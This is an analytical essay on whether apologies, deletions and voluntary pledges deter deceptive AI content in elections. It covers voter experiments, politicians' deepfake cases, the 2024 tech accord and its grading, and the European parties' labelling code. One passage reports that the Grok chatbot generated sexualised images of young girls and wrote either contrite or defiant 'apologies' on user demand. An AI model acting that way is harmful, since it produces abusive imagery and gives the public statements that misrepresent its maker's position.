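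The other controversy concerned Larry Summers, who as president of Harvard suggested that genetic factors help to explain why few women reach the top in science and engineering. Among people who read his apology, 64% thought he should definitely or probably have faced negative consequences, compared with 56% of those who read only his defence that it is vital to raise questions and discuss many factors.

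With roughly 255 people in each group, a gap of eight points falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in a simple comparison, so it is weak evidence that apologies backfire in general. The results for women and liberals are more surprising, since one might have expected them to value an apology most. *Does apologizing work?* (2019), the published version, reports that both were more likely to want Summers punished if they had read his apology, while the effects on other groups were smaller or neutral. Mediaite's *Trump Never Apologizes, Biden Rarely Does* reports a similar split for Paul, with women and liberals about six points less likely to vote for him if he apologised.

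*Should Public Figures Apologize?* (Sunstein 2020) offers two explanations for results like these. An apology can convince people who were unsure that the speaker committed the offence, or that what he did was really objectionable. It also draws attention to the offence, which can come to define him. When an official account posts an AI fake, nobody doubts who published it, so an apology concedes less. It can still settle whether the publisher meant to deceive, which is often the point in dispute.

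Commentators in Verdict, replying to a newspaper article in which Sunstein made a similar case, object that his studies describe a wrong followed at once by a single, unspecified apology. Amends for serious wrongs usually take longer and include changed behaviour. The commentators would like to see studies that measure a person's standing one or five years later. They also reject the assumption that an apology exists to help the person making it, and cite F. W. de Klerk's apology for apartheid, which helped the peace process in South Africa. Their complaint about what an apology is for is fair, but it doesn't much affect the question of deterrence, because a politician facing an election next week will care about their standing next week.

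Pierce Ekstrom and four colleagues tested how a politician's own party responds when he is accused of misconduct, in three experiments with 403, 1,116 and 1,771 people between 2013 and 2019. Reed (2024) reports in *Study shows politicians deny misdeeds because we want to believe them* that participants in the first experiment read an invented news story about "Roger Wimsatt", a senior politician accused of abusing his power, for example by steering government contracts to firms close to his party. The researchers varied his party and whether he denied the accusation aggressively, apologised or said nothing.

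People from Wimsatt's own party responded best to a denial. Apologizing didn't hurt his standing with them, but it helped less than denying. Neither response improved his standing with the other party. In the second experiment, a politician who denied wrongdoing was 12% more likely to keep his own party's support than one who said nothing, and denials worked even better for powerful politicians whose misconduct had served the party.

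Ekstrom told Dolan (2024), in *Partisanship trumps ethics*, that the team had expected voters to punish their own politicians for apologising and found that they did not. This suggests that my illustration, in which supporters turned against the invented politician Wimsatt, was too harsh. If their reaction is zero instead, his net audience reaction after the apology is −0.75, still well below the +1.2 he gets by standing firm. But Wimsatt had not built a career on never backing down, and a politician who has might lose more.

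Other research differs on whether an apology can win over the opposing side. According to University of Georgia's *David Clementson publishes Midterm Election Curse research*, Republican candidates for Congress in Georgia could gain ground with Democrats by asking forgiveness for President Trump's failure to keep some of his campaign promises. Republican voters preferred candidates who urged people to trust Trump and talked about his successes. These candidates were apologising for somebody else, which may be easier to forgive. Still, the result shows a clear choice between pleasing one party and pleasing the other.

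Conservatives may also value apologies less in general. *Conservatives Are More Reluctant to Give and Receive Apologies Than Liberals* (Hornsey, Schumann and colleagues, 2017) reports a nine-nation survey in which conservatives were less willing to apologise and less likely to forgive after receiving an apology. This seems to conflict with Hanania's finding that liberals judged an apology more harshly. Both can be true if liberals forgive more readily in their own lives but treat a public figure's apology for a remark about women as a confession.

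Real apologies have also fared poorly. *Apologies as signals for change?* examined statements by prominent men accused of sexual misconduct during the #MeToo movement. On average, participants rated both the apologies and the men below the midpoint of the scale, though those who believed that personality can change were somewhat kinder. In *A Tale of Two Tweets*, about an athlete's old racist posts, respondents said that an apology and evidence of personal growth would make them judge him less harshly, but people may not react to real apologies the way they predict.

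The offences in these experiments were remarks, sexual misconduct and abuses of office. None involved AI-made content, so how voters would respond to an apology for a deepfake is still unknown.

### Wilders and Strache

A full apology admits the act, calls it wrong and addresses the person it harmed. Geert Wilders, who leads the Dutch far-right Party for Freedom, came close to one in October 2025. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* had revealed that two of his party's members of parliament were behind a Facebook page that published AI images of Frans Timmermans, the leader of the joint Labour and Green list. Some images showed him under arrest, and commenters had posted threats against him. Wilders distanced himself from the images and apologised to Timmermans.

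Wilders is known for provocation, but apologizing did him little harm because the page had not carried his party's name. Its operators had stayed hidden, so supporters had no open defiance to admire, and he could condemn the images without retracting anything he had said himself. The election was two days away, which left his party little time to repeat the conduct, so the case can't show whether the apology changed anything.

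Heinz-Christian Strache apologized to the Austrian broadcaster Armin Wolf in 2018 as a result of a court case. According to Wodak, a judge said twelve days after Strache's Facebook post about Wolf that it could amount to slander, and the director of Wolf's network filed his own complaint the next day. Strache published his apology and paid Wolf within three weeks. The apology is weak evidence of remorse, because Strache had a trial to avoid. But he still lost money, and he could no longer tell undecided people that the post had only been satire without contradicting his apology. Wodak's chronology, which ends that June, lists no second post of this kind about Wolf.

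In May 2019 Strache apologised again, this time voluntarily but much less consistently. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and *Der Spiegel* had published a secret recording from Ibiza in which he discussed possible favours with a woman posing as a Russian oligarch's niece. He resigned and apologised to his supporters and his wife. *Ibizagate* (Karner, 2021) describes how he soon moved from partial regret to counterattack. Strache called the evening a drunken story, said he was sorry but had a clear conscience, and suggested that someone had drugged his drink, though medical experts saw no evidence of this in the recording. He presented the video as an attack on Austria's sovereignty, and his lawyers filed complaints against the people who made it.

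This is the ambiguous half-apology that Wodak describes as a stage of the provocation cycle. It lets each audience hear what it prefers, but it did not save him. His party's vote fell from 26% in 2017 to 16% that September, and it expelled him in December. The recording exposed something he meant to keep private and contradicted the party's image as an enemy of corruption, so his own supporters were among the people he had wronged. He had also lost office, and investigators and journalists were soon pursuing other allegations against him, so it is hard to say whether the apology itself restrained him.

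### Deletion in Fort Bend County

Someone who deletes the material and blames somebody else avoids most of the downsides of apologizing. On 23 October 2026 the campaign of Daniel Wong, the Republican interim judge of Fort Bend County, Texas, posted an AI video on Facebook in which Black people thank him for jobs, food and help with their electricity. A county judge in Texas heads the local government. The caption praised "these brave men and women" and thanked the people "who made this video". *Texas Republican judge faces backlash over AI endorsement video* (Pedler, 2026) reports that viewers noticed that the voices sounded alike and that one speaker's hat misspelled Wong's name.

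Wong's Democratic opponent, Dexter McCoy, accused him of stealing ordinary people's faces to fake Black support, and called it racist. After Gray's (2026) local report, *Fort Bend County Judge race sparks controversy over AI endorsement video*, and other coverage, Wong's campaign confirmed that it had removed the video.

The campaign's communications director, Bobby Eberle, said that a supporter, a Black Democrat, had made the video without the campaign's involvement. The maker had told him that everyone shown was a real supporter and had consented, which Newsweek could not verify. Eberle called it disappointing that McCoy was making the matter about race, and said he would love to film a real video with the same people. He also said, "Obviously, it's AI-generated, we all know that". But the caption did not mention AI, and viewers would have had little reason to look for distorted lettering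 if everyone had known.

The campaign never said that posting the video was wrong. Its statement put "outrage" in quotation marks and stressed that a Democrat was to blame. But a campaign that expected to gain from the row would have left the video up, so Wong's team probably deleted it because they thought the exposure was losing them votes in a diverse county. Deletion limits that loss without any promise about future videos. The election came eleven days after the post, too soon to tell whether the campaign had learned to check what supporters send it.

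### Refusal over the video of the Obamas

In February 2026, Donald Trump refused to apologize for a video posted on his Truth Social account. The video repeated claims of fraud in the 2020 election and, near its end, showed Barack and Michelle Obama's faces on the bodies of apes. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, at first dismissed the criticism as fake outrage and said the clip came from an internet meme that showed Trump as king of the jungle and Democrats as characters from *The Lion King*. After Republicans objected too, including Tim Scott, the party's only Black senator, the White House removed the post and said a staff member had put it up by mistake.

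Trump declined to apologise. He said he had not made a mistake, had seen only the beginning of the video, and condemned the racist part. His defence may be true, because the offensive images appeared only briefly at the end of a clip about something else. It also let him avoid all the drawbacks of apologising except having to admit that the images were racist.

Criticism from Trump's own party seems to have mattered most. Two weeks earlier, when the complaints about the altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong came mainly from journalists, lawyers and opponents, officials had promised more memes. This time senators whose votes Trump needed were complaining, and the post came down the same day. Pressure from allies that leads to a deletion is still a reputational sanction, if a small one. In July 2025 Trump had posted a fake video of federal agents arresting Obama, and neither the criticism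 of that video nor the row over the photograph stopped him from posting the new one.

### The chatbot's "apology"

Around the start of 2026, several news outlets reported that Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, had apologised for generating a sexualised image of young girls. The text expressed deep regret, but Grok wrote it because a user had asked for a heartfelt apology. When another user asked for a defiant refusal to apologise, Grok wrote that too.

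Chatbots can apologise endlessly. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how users judge chatbots' apologies for errors, notes that chatbots don't struggle to say sorry, as people often do. This is the case where κ is zero in the economists' model. Grok has no status to lose and can't promise to change its own safeguards, so readers could learn nothing from its apology about what would happen next. The sexualised images continued until xAI imposed restrictions.

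Musk put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. People can dispute that position, and regulators can hold a company to it. The headlines about Grok's regret may have led some readers to believe that xAI had admitted fault when it had not, which would have reduced the pressure on the company to make a real apology.

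## The technology companies' election accord of 2024

Companies can also promise good conduct before any misconduct is found. On 16 February 2024, twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of political leaders and security officials. The number of signatories later grew to 27. Billions of people were due to vote that year. In January, someone had used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice in phone calls to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary.

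The signatories had customers, advertisers and regulators to worry about, so a voluntary pledge should have worked better on them than on a defiant politician. Outsiders also spent a year asking what the companies had done.

### What the companies promised

The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) defines deceptive AI election content as "convincing" AI-generated audio, video or images that deceptively fake or alter how candidates, election officials and other key people in an election look, sound or act. The definition also covers AI-generated content that gives voters false information about when, where and how to vote.

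The companies made eight commitments "through 2024". They would develop technology to identify AI images or certify genuine ones, assess the risk of deceptive election content from their own models, try to detect such content on their platforms, and try to deal with it appropriately. They would also share methods with one another, tell the public how they handle such content, consult academics and civil society groups, and support public education.

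Most of the accord's commitments are promises to make an effort. The companies were "seeking to" detect fakes and "working toward" marking AI content "as appropriate", and many of the examples follow the words "this might include". They did not promise to remove anything. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that each company rightly had its own content policies and that the accord was not meant to "impose a straitjacket on everybody" (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*).

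The definition also leaves out products sold mainly to businesses and, as Governing's *Big Tech's New Rules of the Road for AI and Elections* points out, AI-written text. Platforms were to take particular care to protect satire and political expression. The altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong would probably have fallen outside the definition, because she was neither a candidate nor an election official.

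The accord had no deadline except the end of the year. It had no measures of success, audits or penalties, and no procedure for expelling a company that ignored it. It also did not bind the campaigns, parties and propagandists who make the fakes. The companies only said they hoped others would make similar commitments, and European parties did sign their own pledge that spring.

### How a public promise is supposed to bind

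After the February 2024 accord, someone who found a fake video of a candidate on a large platform could quote the company's own promise, instead of only complaining that the platform ought to do better. Customers who care little about deepfakes may still think worse of a company that breaks its word, so a pledge should make exposure more damaging.

The illustrative company gains 1 from a breach and faces a net audience reaction of −3.8 if exposed, so it stops misbehaving once its chance of exposure passes about 0.26. Suppose that breaking a pledge worsens the reaction to −5. The company then stops at a chance of 0.2, so the pledge helps a little. But if the chance is only 0.1, its expected payoff is still 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and it carries on. Raising the chance to 0.3 would stop it without any pledge, because its expected payoff would be 1 − 1.14 = −0.14.

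A company in this position can gain by signing a pledge it does not intend to keep. At a 0.1 chance of exposure, breaking the promise adds only 0.12 to its expected loss, so the company benefits from signing if the goodwill from the announcement is worth more than that. Customers then learn as little from the signature as they would from an apology that requires no sacrifice.

Outsiders can shame a signatory only if its promise is clear enough to break, they can see what the company does, and they have a common measure for comparing companies. Under the accord's wording, a platform that labels almost nothing can still maintain that it was "seeking to" detect fakes. Outsiders can see whether a particular post has a label, but not how many fakes the platform missed or whether its engineers tested a model for election risks.

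Some signatories made it harder for outsiders to check on them. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* notes that Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow posts on its platforms, and that X made access to its data prohibitively expensive. OpenAI's rules barred outside researchers from deliberately bypassing its safeguards without its support, which makes it hard to test whether they work. In CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections*, Dhanaraj Thakur of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, asked, "what exactly are they doing and to what extent is it effective?"

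David Vorhaus, Google's director for global election integrity, told the same reporter that Google welcomed scrutiny. Dave Leichtman of Microsoft expected people to look back after the election and agree that the companies had done a good job, but nobody had decided what would count as a good job.

### Grading the companies on their own word

The Brennan Center for Justice, a left-leaning policy institute at New York University, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable" in a 2024 commentary. A year after the signing, it published the fullest assessment of them, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

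The companies had three chances to report their progress. In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them asking for details. In September the accord's website published their updates. In December the Brennan Center emailed all 27 companies and asked what else they had done.

About 85% of the companies gave Senator Mark Warner some information. His office published twenty replies in *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024) and named four companies that had not answered: Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota. Nota, which makes AI tools for newsrooms, posted an update on the accord's website the following month. Being named may have prompted the update, though it was also due.

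Fewer than half of the companies took up each of the other two opportunities, according to the Brennan Center. Twelve answered its email. The accord's website has fourteen updates, slightly more than half of 27, but two are from GitHub and LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and the Center may have counted them differently. Companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments across the three rounds, and 75% in their replies to Warner. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times.

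The Center rated each report on each commitment as met, partly met or not met, and skipped commitments that made no sense for a company's products. It then combined the rounds by keeping each company's best rating. The Brennan Center's company-by-company evaluations (2025) give these totals for six signatories:

| Company | Reports filed | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
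| Amazon | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Adobe | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Zefr | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

These ratings reflect how well companies reported their work more than the work itself. *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the Center accepted the companies' claims as true without checking them against outside information. The Center also judged vaguely worded commitments less strictly. Companies that filed no report in a given round received 65.5% of the "not met" ratings, so a firm that did good work but did not report it got the same rating as one that did nothing. Zefr, an advertising technology company, had only two chances to report, because Warner's office never wrote to it.

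Amazon's case shows how generous the method could be. In Amazon's January 2025 email to the Center, Schrantz (2025) described testing the company's new models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for the capacity to deceive, but did not mention elections. The Center still raised Amazon's rating on assessing its models for election risks from partly met to met, perhaps because of material on other Amazon pages.

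I don't blame the Center for this, since it had no better evidence and published its method. It recommends that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, with outside experts supervising the auditors. It also hopes that closer scrutiny by journalists and academics will make breaking a pledge more damaging to a company's reputation. Such scrutiny could work for Adobe or Google, but the companies that never reported seem to have suffered little more than a bad mark in a table that few of their customers will have read.

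### X as a signatory

X's participation in the Munich announcement was a surprise, because Elon Musk had sharply cut its content moderation teams after buying the company, then called Twitter. He also described himself as a "free speech absolutist". Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, said that every company had a responsibility to safeguard free and fair elections, and that X would combat AI threats while protecting free speech.

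X reported only once, in a letter to Warner dated 7 June 2024. Fernández (2024), who ran X's government affairs for the United States and Canada, described a policy against synthetic, manipulated or out-of-context media that may deceive people and lead to harm. X could delete or label such posts and suspend the accounts behind them. It was still "working on" a way for users to label their own AI content and "exploring" ways to detect it.

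The letter relies mainly on Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write corrections to posts. Fernández reported that about 3,500 notes on images and videos were showing on more than 331,000 posts and had been seen 1.1 billion times. He also cited outside research that found users reposted a post 61% less often once it had a note. The system suits AI fakes well because a note follows an image from post to post.

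But a note appears only when volunteers who have usually disagreed in the past both find it helpful. They should agree much more easily on a note about a faked hurricane photograph than on one about a fake of a candidate. Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), an open letter from 24 civil society groups, cites research from the 2024 election that found such notes failed to keep up with false claims. Researchers who sampled American candidates' apparently AI-made images on X found no labels from the platform.

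The Brennan Center rated one of X's commitments, on dealing with deceptive content, as met because X had a written policy. The center could not judge how often X applied it.

Seven weeks after the letter, in late July 2024, news organisations reported that Musk had shared a video imitating a campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then vice president. In it, an AI copy of her voice called her a "diversity hire". The video's creator had labelled it a parody, but Musk's post did not repeat the label. Musk replied to critics that parody is legal in America.

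His defence has some force. Few candidates would describe themselves that way, and the accord's signatories had promised to protect satire. But the voice was realistic, and people who saw only Musk's post missed the clearest sign that it was a joke. X's policy covers media shared "in a deceptive manner or with false context" if it is likely to cause widespread confusion or serious harm. Whether the video met that test is a matter of judgment, and to enforce the policy, X's staff would have had to rule against the company's owner.

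The accord gave no one else the authority to decide whether X had broken it, and X remained a signatory. Critics could point out that X had signed a promise about deepfakes of candidates, and Musk's admirers could reply that he had broken no promise. Amy Klobuchar and Warner, the two senators who had pressed the companies hardest, wrote again to technology executives about deepfakes already in circulation and asked for answers by 1 October, according to Broadband Breakfast.

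### Who signs voluntary pledges

O'Brien and Swenson thought the vague commitments and the lack of binding rules probably helped to win over such a varied group. Companies that expect to break a strict pledge stay away from it, but they can sign a loose one, so their signatures don't distinguish them from careful companies.

Well-known companies with nervous customers gain most from signing. Midjourney, whose image generator was already popular, was absent from the launch and did not immediately explain why. xAI, which makes Grok, is not among the 27 signatories either. These absences matter because someone who wants to make a fake of a candidate can use whichever tool has the fewest safeguards. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center told Governing that the companies' promises cannot stop people who use unsecured open-source systems.

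Companies with a lot to lose do not always behave well. In 2000 the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox published a study of Responsible Care, a programme in which American chemical companies promised to improve their environmental record. The trade association running it did not punish members who fell short. King and Lenox found that members tended to pollute more than comparable companies outside the programme and improved more slowly. Some firms had apparently joined because they needed a better reputation, and without sanctions, membership did little to change their behaviour.

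The election accord may have attracted different kinds of companies from those that joined the chemical industry's emissions programme. King and Lenox could reach a conclusion about that programme only because American law required factories to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they had joined. No law required the signatories in Munich or their competitors to report how many fakes people made with their tools or posted on their platforms, so nobody can tell whether the accord attracted careful companies, the worst offenders or some of each.

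### The labels, and a year without a catastrophe

Many of the companies did build what they had promised. In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, Google described extending its SynthID watermark to text, audio and video. In May 2024, TikTok and Meta began labelling AI images that other companies' tools had marked. OpenAI was adding content credentials (signed data that record how a file was made) to DALL·E 3 images, and had trained its systems to refuse requests for images of real people.

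ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, was expanding the automated tools that stop users from cloning major candidates' voices. It lets people clone voices only after they have given contact and billing details, so it can trace a recording to the account that made it. This could deter people who would otherwise use a throwaway name, whether or not they care about their reputation.

It is unclear how much of this the accord caused. Michigan Public's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) reported at the launch that the companies were largely listing work already under way. Meta had marked images from its own generator since 2023 and had required political advertisers to disclose their use of AI since January 2024. TikTok had offered creators a labelling tool since 2023. The clearest example of the accord's influence is GitHub, a code-sharing site. In April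 2024 it changed its rules on tools for making disinformation and non-consensual intimate images, and described the change as in line with its commitments under the accord. It then acted against projects that broke the new rules.

Company staff can also argue for a budget more easily when they can point to a date and to peers who have made the same promise. There would be no public evidence of this effect, but it may be the most useful thing the accord did.

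The companies' defenders can add that 2024 passed without the disaster many people feared. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI disinformation changed the result of any major election. Warner, who has no reason to favor the industry, wrote in his March 2026 letters to technology companies (Warner, 2026) that the fakes directed at American voters had largely failed to affect the elections. The closest exception is Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election because of evidence of Russian interference. Just Security reports that the court cited the extensive use of AI, which is broader than a finding that a fake changed the result.

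There is little basis for crediting the pledge with how the 2024 elections went, because nobody knows how they would have gone without it and there are other good explanations. Many voters had already made up their minds, and anyone who wanted to mislead the rest could use a misleading caption or an ordinary edit. The companies acknowledged in the accord itself that such "cheapfakes" serve the same purposes as AI fakes. Makers of fakes could also turn to companies that had made no such pledge. The best evidence that the signatories' safeguards prevented many fakes would be their own records of refused requests and removed posts, but the accord set no common format for publishing them.

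### After the accord lapsed

The commitments expired at the end of 2024, so Meta did not break them when it announced in January 2025 that it would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes from users instead. Four months earlier, it had cited its fact-checking partners in its progress update. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased.

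The Munich Security Conference brought together 25 people from technology companies, governments, universities and civil society that February to discuss the accord and the future of AI and elections, according to its page on *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*. The signatories do not appear to have agreed on a successor to the accord. In March 2026, with the American midterms approaching, Warner asked companies for new public commitments that were much more specific than the accord's. He wanted platforms to keep a public database of manipulated media that broke their rules, and AI companies to set up rapid channels for journalists to check suspicious files.

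In June the 24 civil society groups asked companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord, which suggests that the groups did not consider them committed to it. The groups wrote that several platforms had cut back their election programmes over the previous year and a half. They also asked each company to report before and after the vote, with figures on the problems it had found and what it had done about them.

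Companies made their own plans instead. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compares the plans of those three companies, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* describes OpenAI's as building on the 2024 commitments. A company can revise its own plan at any time without breaking a promise to anyone else. Meanwhile, campaigns, which had never signed the accord, were spending heavily on AI advertisements.

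On 9 November 2026, six days after the midterms, some of the same companies signed a different pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI.

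The Paris Call covers the most advanced AI models and dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control. It mentions neither elections nor faked images, so it doesn't renew the Munich accord. Only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed both. Google and Meta, which signed in Munich, did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did the governments of the United States and China, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the new pledge is too weak.

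However, the Paris signatories went further than the Munich ones on checking. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their model evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them. Developers will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The wording also seems to have moved toward more checking. The version published in Ottawa calls for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "verification". The signatories set no date for publishing the first findings.

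## The European parties' code of conduct of 2024

On 9 April 2024, less than eight weeks after technology companies signed the Munich accord, ten European political parties signed a code of conduct for that June's elections to the European Parliament. Unlike the companies, which make AI tools and host what people post, the parties run election campaigns and might want to use fakes themselves. They also made a much plainer promise than the companies had, agreeing to use AI-made content only if they labelled it. By June, researchers had found one of the ten parties ignoring that rule almost completely.

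A European political party is an alliance of national parties. The European People's Party, for example, brings together centre-right parties. Most voters choose between national parties and hardly know the alliances exist. This weakened the code more than anything in its wording did.

### What the parties promised

International IDEA, an intergovernmental institute in Stockholm that supports democracy, drafted the code. According to International IDEA (2024), it drew on a European Commission recommendation of December 2023, consultations with civil society groups and its experience with a 2021 Dutch code on online political advertising. It and the Commission then negotiated the text with the parties. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, hosted the signing in Brussels and said she wanted a competition of ideas, not "dirty manipulative methods such as AI deepfakes".

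Nine parties signed at the ceremony. The European Commission's *Vice-President Jourová hosts signing ceremony of the Code of Conduct* (2024) lists them and adds that Identity and Democracy, an alliance of the nationalist right, had declared that it would join. Later that day, an official of the alliance told the news agency dpa that it had signed. The Brussels Times' *EU strengthens rules on campaigning ahead of 2024 elections* (2024) describes this as signing "off camera". Neither report explains why the alliance did not sign at the ceremony, but a photograph beside a commissioner is unlikely to have pleased the voters of parties that campaign against Brussels.

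The third of the fourteen commitments in International IDEA's *Code of Conduct for the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2024) deals with AI and gives signatories two duties. They must not produce, use or spread deceptive audio, images or video that alter or fake candidates, officials or anyone else with a part in the election, whether or not they use AI. They must also clearly label any AI-generated content they use. The second duty covers all AI content, so a party that decorates a poster with an unlabelled AI-made wheat field has broken the code, although it has probably misled nobody about anything important.

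Signatories also promised to remove offending content without delay, to cooperate with journalists and researchers who check on them, and to hold a review after the election. But the code is voluntary by its own terms, has no penalties, and gives nobody the power to rule on a complaint. The Commission and International IDEA described it as a checklist that the media and citizens could use to monitor the campaign, so enforcement depended entirely on publicity.

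The code serves that purpose better than the companies' accord, in which the companies mostly promised to make an effort. Anyone who recognises a party's picture as AI-made can see whether the party has labelled it.

### Who had to keep the promise

The code applies to the European parties "and any member parties signing up to it", so a national party took on no duty when its alliance signed. According to a report carried by the Georgian broadcaster Rustavi 2 (2024), national parties direct the campaign on the ground, while the code would affect only what the alliances themselves publish.

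The alliances were supposed to close this gap. Marilyn Neven of International IDEA told The Brussels Times that they had promised to encourage their member parties to sign. Seven national parties appear on the institute's list: the Christian Democrats, the Greens and the Social Democrats in Finland, the Swedish Social Democrats, the Danish Conservatives, the Irish Labour Party and Germany's Free Voters. None is from France, Italy, Spain or Poland. Identity and Democracy's two largest members, Rassemblement National in France and Lega in Italy, had not signed, but neither had any of their rivals at home.

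A national party lost nothing by staying out of the code. It had broken no promise, and the organisers published a list of those who had signed but not of those who had refused. Almost 60 national parties replied to a European Commission survey, and one in Sweden reported that it had decided not to follow the code, but the Commission's staff did not name it. By contrast, US Senator Warner's office had named the four companies that ignored his letter.

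### Identity and Democracy and its members

The fullest account of what Identity and Democracy did is *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. It reports that the alliance had used the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion dozens of times since at least autumn 2023. The pictures showed migrants "invading" Europe, tractors at farmers' protests and unflattering versions of EU politicians. DFRLab found a label on one of them.

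It concluded that nearly all of these posts violated the code. That is a little too sweeping, because the alliance published some of them before the code existed. One video with nine AI images, about an "alarming migration crisis", first appeared in October 2023 and reached 29,406 users on Facebook and Instagram. DFRLab also highlights three posters of AI-made migrants that urged members of the European Parliament not to vote for a new migration pact. Parliament voted on the pact on 10 April, one day after the code was signed, so those posters may also predate it. However, the alliance had agreed to promptly remove content that broke the code, and it left the pictures up without labels.

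Rassemblement National ran a petition website called "Europe without them", aimed at Emmanuel Macron and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. At least three petitions carried AI images. The campaign's hashtag drew nearly 14,000 mentions on X and, according to a commercial analysis tool, reached 4.12 million users. The most-viewed post with the hashtag, an AI-made image of a soldier with a rifle in front of an EU flag, had just over 7,000 views. The 4.12 million figure probably counts everyone who could have seen a post, so it is a poor measure of how many people looked at an AI image.

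Matteo Salvini, who leads Lega and is Italy's deputy prime minister, reached far more people from his own account. Between 22 May and 4 June he posted a series of AI-made posters with the slogan "Less Europe, More Italy". One showed a pregnant man and had 612,000 views on X. He illustrated another post, about allegations that Muslim pupils had refused to study Dante, with an image of bearded men burning a copy of the *Divine Comedy*.

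Signatories and non-signatories were not clearly separate. DFRLab found that Identity and Democracy's French website shared an IP address with Rassemblement National's. This may only mean that one company hosted both sites, but if the same staff worked on them, they could publish a picture under the name of whichever party hadn't signed.

### A count of French campaign posts

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, studied France more systematically in *Artificial Elections* (Romano, Schueler and colleagues, 2024). It covered 38 parties and coalitions from across the political spectrum, checking 38 websites and 138 social media accounts for May and June 2024. Those months included the European vote and most of the campaign for the French parliamentary election that followed. Three investigators judged each suspicious image separately, and they counted it only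 if three software tools also supported their finding, which must have left out some AI images.

They found 51 posts with AI images, 25 of them different from one another. Neither the parties nor the platforms had labelled a single one. The table puts these results beside DFRLab's:

| Party | Signed the code? | AI content that researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and Democracy | Yes | Dozens of images, one with a label |
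| Lega | No | A series of posts by Matteo Salvini |
| Reconquête | No | 33 posts |
| Les Patriotes | No | 9 posts |
| Rassemblement National | No | 7 posts |
| L'Alliance Rurale | No | 1 post |
| Union des Démocrates et Indépendants | No | 1 post |

Reconquête, a party to the right of Rassemblement National on immigration, accounts for most of the total because it posted eleven times on each of three platforms. Les Patriotes, which wants France to leave the EU, mainly reposted pictures that supporters had made. The researchers confirmed no AI images on the official accounts of the other 33 parties and coalitions. Euronews (2024) notes that the study did not cover candidates' personal posts or what fans made.

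Romano and colleagues write of "critical negligence" by parties and platforms in keeping their labelling commitments. The charge is fair for the platforms, since several had promised in Munich to work on detecting and marking AI content. It is doubtful for the parties, because none of the five had signed the code and they were disregarding an expectation that other people had written down.

### Missing labels and actual deception

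Romano and colleagues also classify the images as deceitful, arguing that they dramatise events and present a misleading picture of the country. This conflates deceptive content with unlabelled AI-generated content, which the code treats separately. A soldier in front of a flag illustrates an argument about a European army. The party could have hired an illustrator or bought a stock photograph, and no rule would have required it to disclose this. A signatory that posted the picture without a label would breach the code, but the picture does not misrepresent any candidate or event.

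Pictures of Macron and von der Leyen come closer to breaking the code's ban on deception, because they show real officials. Salvini posted one of Macron in camouflage with an EU armband. Few viewers would believe that Macron had really joined the military, so the picture works more like a cartoon. The ban covers content that "falsely or deceptively" alters an official, and a party could argue at length about whether a costume does that.

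The hardest cases are images that show no real person. Someone who takes the image of men burning Dante for a photograph will think that an alleged quarrel about a school syllabus ended in a book-burning. A realistic crowd of invented migrants can give a false idea of how many people are arriving. Yet the code's ban on deceptive fakes mentions only candidates, officials and others with a stake in the election. A label would have helped most with these images, because they could mislead and the ban did not cover them.

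Romano and colleagues read the comments under the posts and found that hardly anyone questioned the images. They take this as a sign that the public is easily fooled. It could equally mean that supporters knew the images were artificial and didn't care, as the Indian consultant believed of the voters who saw his cartoonish candidate. The comments can't show which explanation is right, because people seldom remark on things they find unimportant.

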